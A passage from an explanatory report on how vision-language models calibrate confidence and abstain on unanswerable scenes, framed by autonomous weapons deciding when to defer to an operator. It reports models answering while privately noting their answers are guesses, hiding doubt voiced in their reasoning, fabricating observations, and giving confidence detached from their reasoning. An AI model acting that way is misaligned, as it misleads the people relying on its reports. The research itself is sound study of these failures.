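The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two confidence scores. If a model gives its description of a stretcher a confidence of 0.2 and its reasoning 0.9, the overall confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

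During training, the model earns

$$R = z - 2\,(\Phi - z)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is an estimate of how certain the model's description of the image is.

The first two terms change the incentive to guess. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, the best overall confidence to report is 0.1, and the two terms average −0.08. A reply that is sure to be wrong but reports zero confidence, which amounts to saying "I don't know", earns 0 from the same terms. It therefore beats the guess whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Scoring by accuracy alone never favours such a reply, but a break-even point of 50% is still far below the 99% in the bus example.

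The last term needs a value for $s$. The researchers had no labels showing whether each description was correct, so they estimated $s$ from the model's own probabilities. First they hid 80% of the image behind random patches and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image rather than on language priors. Then they measured entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token at each step. The estimate is high when the change is large and the entropy is low. They rescaled each estimate to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the others in the same training batch.

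This estimate can fail when a model mistakes the stretcher for a rifle. Hiding most of the stretcher would likely lower the probability of "rifle", because the description depends on the image. The model also puts most of its probability on "rifle", so entropy is low. Both measurements raise $s$, so training rewards the model for high visual confidence in a misreading.

The researchers tested the estimate on 1,500 image descriptions, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge which were correct. Its AUROC was 0.746, so in about a quarter of pairs with one correct and one incorrect description, it ranked the incorrect one higher. It beat the other estimates they tried, but it's a noisy training target.

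Even so, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76 across thirteen benchmarks and cut its ECE from 0.421 to 0.098. The strongest competing methods reached an average AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.167. Accuracy rose from 52% to 73%, which explains part of the fall in ECE. The original model was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 94%. If it had kept that confidence and only become more accurate, its ECE would have fallen to about 0.21.

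Splitting the confidence into two figures but leaving out the visual term gave an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.68, about the same as RLCR. Results improved when the researchers added the visual estimate and also varied the penalty on individual words by up to 10%, depending on how certain the model was of each word.

The researchers also tested directly whether visual confidence falls when a model misreads an image, by labelling by hand whether each model had read the image correctly in 1,000 problems. The original model reported high visual confidence either way, but after training its visual confidence was much lower when it had misread the image. Training also cut its average confidence on the problems without diagrams from 0.70 to 0.22, while confidence on the complete problems fell only from 0.93 to 0.83.

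Some misreadings still received an overall confidence above 0.40. In a manual review of wrong answers above that level, the largest group involved visual details that the model had misperceived or that didn't exist.

### Does the confidence depend on what the model wrote?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (September 2026) examined another aspect of the same method. A person checking their own work would normally become less confident on finding a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested whether a VLM's confidence changes similarly when its description, reasoning or answer, which they collectively call the trajectory, changes.

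Their Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) has two forms. Both use the average of the confidence figures that the model might write, weighted by their probabilities and scaled from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is this expected confidence, then

$$\text{TGS-self} = \text{average of } \bigl[\mu(\text{trajectory visible}) - \mu(\text{trajectory hidden})\bigr]$$

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \text{average of } \bigl[\mu(\text{good trajectory}) - \mu(\text{flawed trajectory})\bigr]$$

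For TGS-self, the model writes its description, reasoning and answer as usual. The software then hides the description and reasoning while the model produces its confidence figure, leaving the image, question and answer available. A score near zero means that hiding the text makes little difference to confidence on average, and a negative score means that confidence rises.

For TGS-pair, the researchers used another model to write a good trajectory for each question and then put one error into it, leaving everything else the same. The error was in a detail of the description (such as a count, a colour or the identity of an object), a step in the reasoning or the final answer. If a model reports a confidence of 0.90 for the good version and 0.84 for the flawed one, the score for that pair is 0.06.

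Yang and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-VL models with versions trained by the method in *VL-Calibration*, averaging over ten benchmarks, most of them mathematical:

| | 4B original | 4B calibrated | 8B original | 8B calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

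The 4B and 8B models have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Calibration training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but both forms of TGS fell. The 4B model's negative TGS-self is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 8B model's is only just below zero. The safest reading is that the original models made slight use of their written reasoning when reporting confidence, and the calibrated models made almost none.

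TGS-pair was lowest for errors in the description of the image. This is a concern for deferral, because a false detail such as "rifle" in place of "pole" should lower confidence. But the test is hard. The false details changed a median of only 1.6% of the words, and a separate VLM used as a judge picked out the flawed description in only 75.5% of the pairs it checked. The final answer also remained correct in these pairs, so high confidence was partly justified for a model that reports only one overall score. This justification doesn't apply to the calibrated models, because Yang and colleagues used those models' visual confidence to score errors in the description.

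The models' confidence didn't consistently fall when they expressed doubt either. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the original 4B model's reasoning trajectories and 57.2% of the calibrated model's. The researchers measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed. The original model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. The calibrated model's confidence changed more often, but neither model showed a systematic fall. Some of these rechecks may have corrected a mistake, in which case confidence shouldn't fall, but the lack of an overall pattern suggests that an operator can't rely on the confidence figure to reflect hesitation in the text.

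In another test, the researchers swapped in different descriptions of the same image and found that confidence often hardly changed, especially in the calibrated model. This is weaker evidence of a fault because they had asked for descriptions consistent with the image, and confidence need not change when a faithful description is reworded.

A low TGS also doesn't prove that confidence ignores the image. A model could judge its answer by using the image again and ignoring its written reasoning, in which case TGS-self would be near zero even though the confidence was well founded. For these models at least, the low scores do mean that the stated confidence can't be treated as a review of the written reasoning. A soldier who reads a careful description followed by "9 out of 10" can't assume that the 9 depends on how careful the description is.

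### Telling hard scenes from easy ones

If the calibrated models make so little use of their reasoning, their AUROC of 0.76 needs another explanation. They may have learned which questions are hard.

A model can score well on confidence metrics even if its confidence depends only on the lighting. In an invented example, a model interprets 100 frames filmed in good light, getting 90 right, and 100 filmed in poor light, getting 40 right. It reports 90% confidence for every frame in good light and 40% for every frame in poor light, so its ECE is zero. Of the 9,100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 5,400, lower confidence in 400, and equal confidence in 3,300. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650)/9,100 = 0.77, although right and wrong answers in the same light always get the same confidence.

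Such a model would be useful, because a weapon that deferred every frame in poor light would defer 60 of the 70 errors, along with 40 correct answers. The other ten errors, such as mistaking a stretcher for a rifle in full daylight, would remain, with the same 90% confidence as the correct answers in good light.

Yang and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a model could reach a low expected calibration error by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The hand-labelled problems in *VL-Calibration* suggest that visual confidence carries some information about misreadings. But they may not show whether the model detects a misreading or only recognizes that the image is hard, because a model is likely to misread more of the hard images. The tests with missing diagrams don't show this either, since a missing image is much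 easier to notice than a misread detail.

Learned difficulty might also explain why the gains didn't carry over to other kinds of images. Yang and colleagues tested the models on part of GQA, a collection of questions about real-world images. After calibration training, AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.614 for the 4B model and from 0.610 to 0.600 for the 8B model. AUROC also hardly changed on part of MM-Vet, which tests a mixture of visual skills. The benchmarks with the large gains consist mostly of mathematical diagrams, and a weapon's camera produces images much more like those in GQA. *VL-Calibration* does report gains on A-OKVQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, but they are smaller than its average gains. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.70 for the 4B model and from 0.64 to 0.69 for the 8B model.

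A low ECE doesn't show that a model rarely misreads images. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. A weapon with a sensible confidence threshold would defer all of that model's answers, so the errors would do no harm.

To test whether confidence falls because of a misreading or only because an image is hard, researchers could ask a model the same question about the same image many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and keep the images it reads correctly only some of the time. Since the difficulty of each image is the same for every reply, lower confidence in the wrong replies would carry information about the particular misreading. This test would leave out images that the model misreads every time. Those would need to be compared with similar images that it reads correctly, such as stretchers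 and rifles filmed from the same height in the same light.

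## Do models decline to answer when the image does not support an answer?

A weapon's model could decline to answer instead of reporting a confidence figure. Researchers test this ability with unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is always to abstain. The results depend heavily on how the researchers made the questions and on whether the prompt mentions declining.

### How researchers make a question unanswerable

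Some unanswerable questions arise naturally. For VizWiz (2018), blind people asked questions about photographs they had taken, some of which were too blurry or badly framed to provide an answer.

Most later benchmarks start with answerable questions and alter them. UNK-VQA (2024) includes pictures with an object masked or copied to another place, and questions with a changed noun or attribute. MM-UPD (2025) pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version. For example, if a picture shows two people with a stretcher and the options are "a rifle", "a ladder" and "a stretcher", removing the last option makes the question unsolvable. As *Dr. No* (2026) explains, one of MM-UPD's measures gives credit only if a model answers the solvable version correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable one, so a model can't score well by declining every question. The multiple-choice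 form of UNK-VQA lists "Unanswerable" among the options, which makes it explicit that declining is possible.

MM-AQA, a benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues (April 2026), has 2,079 questions, 942 of them unanswerable. About a quarter of the questions come from MMMU, a set of exam questions, and the rest are about multi-page documents. To make exam questions unanswerable, the researchers first sorted them by how much each depended on its image. If the image was essential, they damaged it, for example by covering at least 70% of it with black rectangles or dividing every pixel's brightness by 15. Otherwise they reworded the question. In the documents, they hid pages, erased or changed numbers, merged table columns, or added a note that contradicted the text.

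Two VLMs then checked each altered question. The researchers kept it if both models labeled it unanswerable, altered it again or discarded it if both could justify an answer, and reviewed it by hand if the models disagreed. Human reviewers confirmed that about 98% of a sample of the accepted questions were unanswerable.

This check may make the benchmark overstate how well models notice gaps in the evidence. Most of the surviving questions are ones that VLMs recognized as unanswerable when asked to check, and the checking models came from the same family as the models in the test. The check would mostly have removed questions whose gaps current VLMs miss even when asked to look for them.

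### Clues in the wording and the picture

Altering a question can also leave clues to whether it is answerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such clues in three older benchmarks. Using vectors from a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they trained a small classifier on either the question alone or the picture alone to predict whether the question was answerable. If a benchmark requires a model to compare the question with the picture, the classifier should do no better than guessing with only one of them.

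Using only the question text, the classifier was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD, and 99.8% of the time on the part where the correct option was missing. TUBench made its unanswerable table questions by blanking out cells, and the classifier identified them from the pictures alone with 99.7% accuracy. UNK-VQA was much less predictable. The classifier scored 54% from its questions and 53% from its pictures, about what it would get by giving the same prediction every time.

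These figures show that a model could score well on MM-UPD or TUBench by detecting the alterations, but they don't show that any model did. A model that had learned to recognize signs of editing could pass these tests and still have no skill that would help on an armed drone, whose camera would show walls, smoke and dust instead of blank table cells.

He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R (September 2026), uses unedited photographs and asks about the number of objects, their attributes, their positions and any visible text. From 30,386 questions written by a language model, the researchers kept those whose wording gave the fewest clues to whether they were answerable. A second model then checked the unanswerable ones against the photographs, and 926 of 4,066 passed. The researchers paired these with an equal number of answerable questions. On the 300 test questions, the classifier did no better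 than chance. However, the researchers had filtered the questions using vectors from the same VLM, so clues that a different model could use may remain. A human reviewer confirmed the labels and explanations of 93 out of 100 test questions, so a few apparent failures to decline may be labelling errors.

### Declining unprompted and declining when asked

He and Chen first gave models only the photograph and the question. Eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models, available only through their developers' services, declined 16.3%. The researchers then asked the models a different yes-or-no question: "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

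| | Unanswerable questions recognized | Answerable questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, answering directly | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| Open models, asked outright | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Closed models, answering directly | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Closed models, asked outright | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The models could evidently recognize many gaps that they ignored when answering. He and Chen also found signs of missing evidence in the models' internal computation and trained a model to act on them. A similar study on video found such signs too.

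Engineers could have a weapon's software ask the model outright, before every decision, whether the image supports an answer. The rate of declining unprompted therefore matters less than how many answerable scenes asking would stop. Half of VAD-R's questions are unanswerable, but the share in use could be quite different. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scenes are unanswerable and the closed models' rates stay the same. Asking outright would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also stop 284 of the 900 answerable scenes. Three quarters of the cases sent to the operator would then be answerable from the image. Not all of these deferrals would be needless, since the model would have misread some of the scenes.

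Matched pairs can take much less work to make. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), a video test, used a physics simulator to make 1,404 of them. In one case of each pair, the outcome is clear, such as which bin a ball lands in. In the other, an opaque wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early to predict it, or the question itself is faulty. The researchers changed one thing at a time in a simulated scene, so they didn't need to edit any pictures.

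Under an ordinary prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable cases. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 83%. Its accuracy on the answerable cases stayed at 72%, and the share of them it wrongly declined rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. With the same instruction, GPT-5 Pro went from declining 18% of the unanswerable cases to declining 64%, with similarly little harm to its performance on the answerable ones.

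Pramono and colleagues combine these results into one score:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{abstention}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \text{abstention}_{\text{answerable}})$$

A model scores 0 if it always declines or never declines, and 1 if it gets every case right. Across 16 models, the best score was 0.292 with the ordinary prompt and 0.568 with the instruction.

Differences between the tests may explain why caution did so little harm here and so much on VAD-R. In the simulated videos, the answerable video in each pair shows the whole outcome, while many of VAD-R's photographs probably leave room for doubt about, for example, whether every object in a cluttered scene is visible. He and Chen also asked whether a viewer could answer *reliably*, which may set a higher standard than an instruction to admit ignorance. A drone's view of a distant figure seems closer to the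 cluttered photographs, so VAD-R is probably the better guide to how much harm caution would do there.

An answer to an unanswerable question can also mislead whoever reads it. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 such answers from each of six models. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of the answers described something that wasn't in the video. To an operator, one of these answers would look like an observation, with no sign that it was a guess.

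### What caution costs

Adding a second agent that checks the first one's answers also makes a system decline more often. Madhusudhan and colleagues had one copy of a model answer each question and another copy either approve the answer or replace it with "I don't know". On the exam questions, this raised the share of unanswerable questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined from 1.2% to 82.9%, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 went from declining 4.9% of the unanswerable questions to declining 61.7%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 68.3% to 53.6%.

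The drop in accuracy would matter less for a weapon than the benchmark suggests, because the benchmark counts any declined answerable question as a failure. By a rough reconstruction from the published rates, Claude alone got about 182 of the 300 answerable questions right and 118 wrong. With the checker, it got about 115 right and 35 wrong and declined the other 150. If the first agent was about as accurate as Claude alone, the checker removed 70% of the wrong answers and 37% of the right ones.

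So the checker could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, although some of the errors it caught were probably not errors in reading the image. With the checker, the system answered only 35% of all the questions. About 41% of those answers, including answers to unanswerable questions, were still wrong or unsupported, compared with 67% without the checker.

Letting the two agents exchange up to three rounds of comments did not help. Claude declined slightly fewer of the unanswerable questions (77.8%), and its accuracy hardly changed. On the exam questions, Claude did better than in either arrangement when a single prompt told it to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. It then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. The prompt had no such advantage on the documents, where accuracy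 fell to 46.4%. No arrangement in the study scored above 65% on both measures.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off in a setting closer to a figure behind a wall. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on simulated rooms in which a piece of furniture stood between the camera and a target object. The models had to say where the target was, how far away it was or how large it was compared with something else. "Cannot determine" was always an option, and it was the correct answer when less than 5% of the target was visible.

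Recall and precision measure how well a model chose when to abstain. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions, meaning those that could not be answered from the image, that the model declined. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. No model scored above 55% on both.

GPT-4o had the highest recall, declining 63.6% of the unanswerable questions, but its precision was only 41.9%. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, out of every 1,000 questions it would decline about 140 unanswerable ones and 194 answerable ones, and it would answer the other 80 unanswerable ones. GPT-5-mini had higher precision, 62.9%, but declined only 8.4% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance of the two, with 61.8% precision and 51.4% recall.

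The models generally did well when asked whether the target was visible, so many could report that an object was hidden and still answer questions about its location or size. When a prompt made GPT-5-mini first check whether the evidence was sufficient and whether the viewpoint might be misleading, its recall rose to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the questions without the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose "Cannot determine" for 49.3% of the questions about hidden objects and answered the rest. With the image, it had declined 56.0%. Because the two rates are close, some of its abstentions with the image may have depended more on the kind of question than on what the image showed.

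### Missing, damaged and contradictory evidence

How often a model declines to answer depends on how the evidence was altered. Madhusudhan and colleagues compared types of alteration in MM-AQA using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with step-by-step reasoning and a warning about wrong answers. Claude declined 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, for example by hiding pages, and 71.4% of those whose evidence they had corrupted, for example by changing numbers or merging columns. It declined only 37.6% when they left the evidence intact but added a note that contradicted it.

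The researchers conclude that models abstain when evidence is plainly absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. Their examples suggest that this happens because a missing page stops the model's search for an answer early, whereas a table with altered numbers still lets it complete a calculation and reach a result that looks normal.

The figure for contradictory notes comes from only 85 questions, and the original evidence in these documents was still there and still correct. A reader could reasonably trust a company's accounts over an unexplained note at the end, and so answer the question. Some of Claude's answers may have been sensible judgements about which source to believe.

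The exam questions also complicate the contrast between absent and degraded evidence, because Claude declined reworded questions far more often than questions with part of the image missing. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that declining depends on how obvious the problem is in the input. A question about an object that doesn't exist has an obvious flaw, while a partly masked diagram still contains fragments from which a model can construct an answer. Heavy blur or darkness is visible as damage, which may be why Claude declined those images more often than the masked ones.

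The video results fit this explanation. In their original run, Pramono and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6% of questions with a false premise, such as one about a ball of a colour that didn't appear. It declined only 6.5% when the question was sound but the video stopped before the outcome was clear. Across the 16 models, abstention was typically about four times as common for faulty questions as for missing visual evidence. The difference was much smaller in scenes where a wall blocked the view, but there the faulty questions asked about details the video couldn't show, so a model couldn't detect the fault from the wording alone.

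This is the opposite of what deferral requires. A weapon's software would ask the same well-formed question about every frame, such as "Is this person armed?", so any sign that the question can't be answered would have to come from the image. Partial cover, smoke and distance leave only fragments of evidence, much as a masked diagram does, and an enemy who uses decoys or camouflage deliberately creates contradictory evidence.

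### Results from the newest models

Most of these tests used models that are no longer the strongest. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. Its benchmark, ActSpace-Bench, puts a model at one spot in a scanned indoor scene. The model moves through real photographs of the rooms for up to 40 steps, keeping only the starting image and the eight latest views. When it chooses to stop, it answers several questions about distances and directions, and it may reply that an answer cannot be determined. For 63 questions, the researchers had masked every view of an object needed for the answer.

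| | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those attempts | Unanswerable questions declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 79.2% | 0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.4% | 81.5% | 33.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.3% | 67.5% | 15.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.8% | 87.1% | 84.1% | 55.1% |

Human experts, who worked from well-chosen views instead of exploring, declined 81.8% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-6.1 Terra matched that rate, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score, didn't decline any. It declined only 9 of the 63 questions even when it was given the best route through the scene, so that only the masked objects were missing. The newer models therefore widen the range of results, but they don't show that more capable models are better at judging when to abstain.

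In 37.4% of its runs, Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen an object but answered anyway. One note reads "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Liu and colleagues point out that guessing made sense under the scoring, because declining an answerable question earned nothing. Developers could probably use such notes, for instance by having software treat any answer the model calls a guess as an abstention, but the benchmark didn't test this.

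The ranking changes if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough. The published figures imply that about 6.6% of the questions were unanswerable. Of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 would get about 74 right and 26 wrong. Terra would get about 50 right and 8 wrong, and decline the other 42. These figures count partial credit for distance estimates as a share of right answers. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, Terra scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 points. With the 99-point penalty from the school bus example, both models would score far higher by declining every question.

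Terra's caution also had a drawback, since it declined 39% of the answerable questions. Many of these were about objects it had seen earlier but that were no longer in its eight latest views. It declined 71.1% of such questions and scored 89% on the rest. Declining was reasonable given the views it still had, and a longer memory might prevent many of these refusals. A drone circling a building would have the same problem if its model lost the frames that showed who had gone inside.

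Frequent declining does not by itself show that a model is responding to the evidence. Liu and colleagues compared how often each model declined answerable questions when the evidence was in view and when it was never found. Terra distinguished most clearly between the two cases. GLM-4.6V, an open model, declined about 30% of the questions in both cases, and two other models declined more often when the evidence was in view.

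### Scenes that show enough but mislead

A model could decline every unanswerable question and still mistake a stretcher for a rifle, because the image of the stretcher does contain enough evidence to identify it. Zhang and colleagues ran a rare test of abstention on roughly this kind of scene. They placed two objects of the same type, such as two chairs, in a simulated room and moved the camera towards one. Both objects stayed in full view, but the nearer one looked larger compared with the other than it really was. The models had to say which object was really larger, or whether they were the same size. Because some of these views contain cues to the true sizes, such as the floor that both objects stand on, the researchers counted abstention as cautious, neither right nor wrong.

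GPT-5.4 gave the answer that matched the misleading appearance in 61.1% of these views and abstained in 16.7%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 68.4% and abstained in 6.2%, although it had declined to answer about half of the questions about hidden objects.

When models did abstain, their abstentions often did not indicate which views were misleading. Misleading views made up 46.6% of the test, and the rest were ordinary views of similar pairs, so a model abstaining at random would place about 46.6% of its abstentions on misleading views. The figure was 46.8% for GPT-4o and 48.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash did better at 73.6%, but it abstained so rarely that its abstentions would catch few errors.

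Real images produced the same mistake. The researchers collected 35 pairs of household objects, each photographed from two positions so that a different object was nearer each time. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself about which was larger on 30 of the 35 pairs, each time choosing the object that looked larger in the picture. Because contradictory answers can't both be right, comparing views could expose some errors without anyone knowing the true answer, provided the weapon has time to obtain a second view.

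Training helped with this error. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of hidden objects and misleading views, then tested it on new rooms. Before training, the model followed the misleading appearance in 58.6% of cases; afterward, it never did. It abstained on 86.2% of the misleading views and answered the rest correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary views rose from 15.9% to 79.4%. The test was probably small, since the percentages fit a set of only 29 misleading views, and the new rooms came from the same simulator as the training rooms. Even so, the model learned to separate misleading views from ordinary ones, which it had hardly done before. This training was possible because the researchers already knew what the error looked like and could generate thousands of examples, which they could not do for a misreading nobody had anticipated.

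## Do models hold signs of their own ignorance that training could bring out?

When He and Chen asked models directly whether a photograph could support an answer, the models recognized most of the unanswerable questions, although they had declined few of them when answering normally. Models may judge whether the evidence is sufficient only when asked, or they may judge it every time and answer anyway. In the second case, engineers wouldn't have to teach the model a new skill, because they could read the signal from its computation or train it to act on that signal.

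### Reading answerability from a model's activations

A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations without changing the model. If a probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions, the activations contain information about the difference.

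He and Chen took the vector of the last token in the prompt, which the model computes just before it writes the first word of its reply. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of the answerable training questions and, separately, those of the unanswerable ones. The direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one serves as a scale, and each new question gets a score for its position on it:

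$$z = \frac{(h - c)\cdot d}{\sigma}$$

Here $h$ is the question's vector, $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages, $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the scores. A positive score means the question is on the answerable side.

The researchers computed this direction from activations recorded while the model was judging whether questions were answerable, then used it to score activations recorded while the model was answering questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC for the activations from answering was 0.90 on 326 questions that they hadn't used to compute the direction, compared with 0.92 for the activations from judging. For the 7B model, the figures were 0.94 and 0.95. The signal was almost as clear when the models weren't asked to judge answerability, which suggests that they compute something about it every time.

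These questions, from the VAD-R benchmark, may be easier than most because the researchers kept an unanswerable question only if another VLM had confirmed that it couldn't be answered. The probe may score lower on questions that are less obviously unanswerable.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A vector contains thousands of numbers, and a probe will use any of them that differ between answerable and unanswerable images. If most of the unanswerable images in a test are dark, a probe could score well by reading brightness alone, since the model's activations carry the brightness information used to describe pictures. This could happen even if brightness has no effect on whether the model declines to answer.

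One way to rule out such shortcuts is to train a probe on one kind of missing evidence and test it on another. Pramono and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B and their simulated videos. A probe trained on videos where a wall hides the outcome reached an AUROC of 0.76 on videos that stop too early and have no such wall, which suggests it had learned more than how to detect walls. In the opposite direction, the AUROC was 0.88. Across all twelve combinations of training and test sets, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best of 37 layers for each combination.

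They also repeated the test using only the unanswerable videos that the model had answered anyway. The AUROC hardly changed on average, so the information was present even when the model's behaviour did not show it.

To find out whether the information can affect the reply, researchers have to change it. This is called activation steering. Pramono and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's vectors for unanswerable and answerable videos, which gave a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its reply:

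$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the direction influences abstention, steering along it should make the model decline questions that it could answer. The table shows the share of answerable videos that each model declined before and after steering.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt inviting "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

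Every extra abstention here is a mistake, so the experiment shows that the direction influences abstention, not that it improves it. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention. With the prompt that invites abstention, the share of unanswerable videos Qwen declined fell from 67% to 32%. The ordinary prompt seems to block abstention in Qwen almost completely, however strong the signal, while in LLaVA the choice of prompt makes no difference, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

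A model can also express doubt in its written reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. Pramono and colleagues found such doubt in 17% to 24% of the reasoning they examined, depending on the model. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering expressed doubt most often, yet it declined fewer unanswerable questions than the version that doesn't reason first.

Steering can show that a direction causes refusals, but whether the unmodified model refuses may depend on something else. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiments on still images in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They computed a direction from questions that a model had refused or answered on its own. Steering along it increased refusals under several different prompts but didn't make the models refuse ordinary requests to describe a picture.

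The steering results also suggest which gaps are easiest to detect. Directions from the set of videos with walls, including its faulty questions, raised Qwen's abstention on other kinds of video to 75%, compared with only 15% for directions from the set with videos that stop early. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the missing evidence obvious, whereas a video that stops early looks normal until it ends. An image of a stretcher that a model mistakes for a rifle also looks normal, and it isn't missing any evidence, which is what these probes learn to recognize. Catching that error would take a probe trained to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

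### Asking the model again

Some methods need no access to activations. The simplest is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "a rifle" and "he is holding a rifle" count as one. It then measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

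$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose that a model says "rifle" six times, "pole" three times and "shovel" once. The entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

in units called nats. Ten different answers would give 2.30 and ten identical ones would give 0.

The score is also 0 if the model answers "rifle" ten times when shown a stretcher, which is likely when the image vectors strongly favour that reading. Sampling can therefore reveal uncertainty between readings, but it cannot distinguish a consistent misreading from a consistent correct answer.

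VL-Uncertainty also alters the image and the wording between attempts, which might make the model change its answer if its misreading is unstable. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VAD-R, though, He and Chen measured an AUROC of only 0.61 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.69 for semantic entropy. A probe that uses the model's scores for all possible first words of its reply reached 0.91. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same benchmark, while the other two methods needed no training.

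Another approach, self-evaluation, is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Verbalized confidence instead uses a number that the model writes.

*Dr. No* compares stated confidence with self-evaluation on LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an older open model. It uses the paired questions of MM-UPD and gives credit only when the model handles both the solvable and unsolvable versions correctly. On pairs where the unsolvable version lacked the correct option, the model scored 24.6% without either method. Declining whenever its stated confidence was low raised this only to 25.7%. Using self-evaluation instead raised it to 38.7%, but accuracy on the solvable versions fell from 81.1% to 59.2%. A threshold on the average log-probability of the words in the original answer did slightly better, at 41.3%, without a second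 pass.

### Deciding before answering

Instead of reading a signal from outside, He and Chen trained models to act on it. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model commit itself before it starts to reason. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier reads the activations of the later layers and estimates the probability that the question is answerable.
2. The model gives its own probabilities for two letters, A for "answerable" and U for "unanswerable".
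3. The software averages the two estimates and inserts A if the result is at least 0.5, or U if it is lower.
4. The model writes its reasoning and its answer, or its reason for declining, after that letter.

Training first adjusts only the small classifier, then both the classifier and the model. It penalizes the model unless the correct letter's score exceeds the other's by a set margin, and it also teaches the model to follow the letter. A model trained with the margin alone contradicted its own letter in 11% of its replies, for example by choosing U and then answering. With both parts, this happened in less than 1%.

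Action accuracy is the share of questions on which a model correctly chose whether to answer, regardless of whether the answer was right. With Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 56.67% to 86.33%, and the 7B model improved from 59.33% to 88.67%. Since half the test questions were answerable, a model that always answered would score 50%. Performance on three ordinary benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

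He and Chen also tried to change the signal itself by training the model so that its activations while answering resembled those while judging. This improved action accuracy by less than one point over ordinary training. That fits the steering results for Qwen, where a stronger signal had almost no effect under an ordinary prompt. In both cases, the problem seems to be that the signal in the activations has little effect on the reply.

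### Turning features up and down

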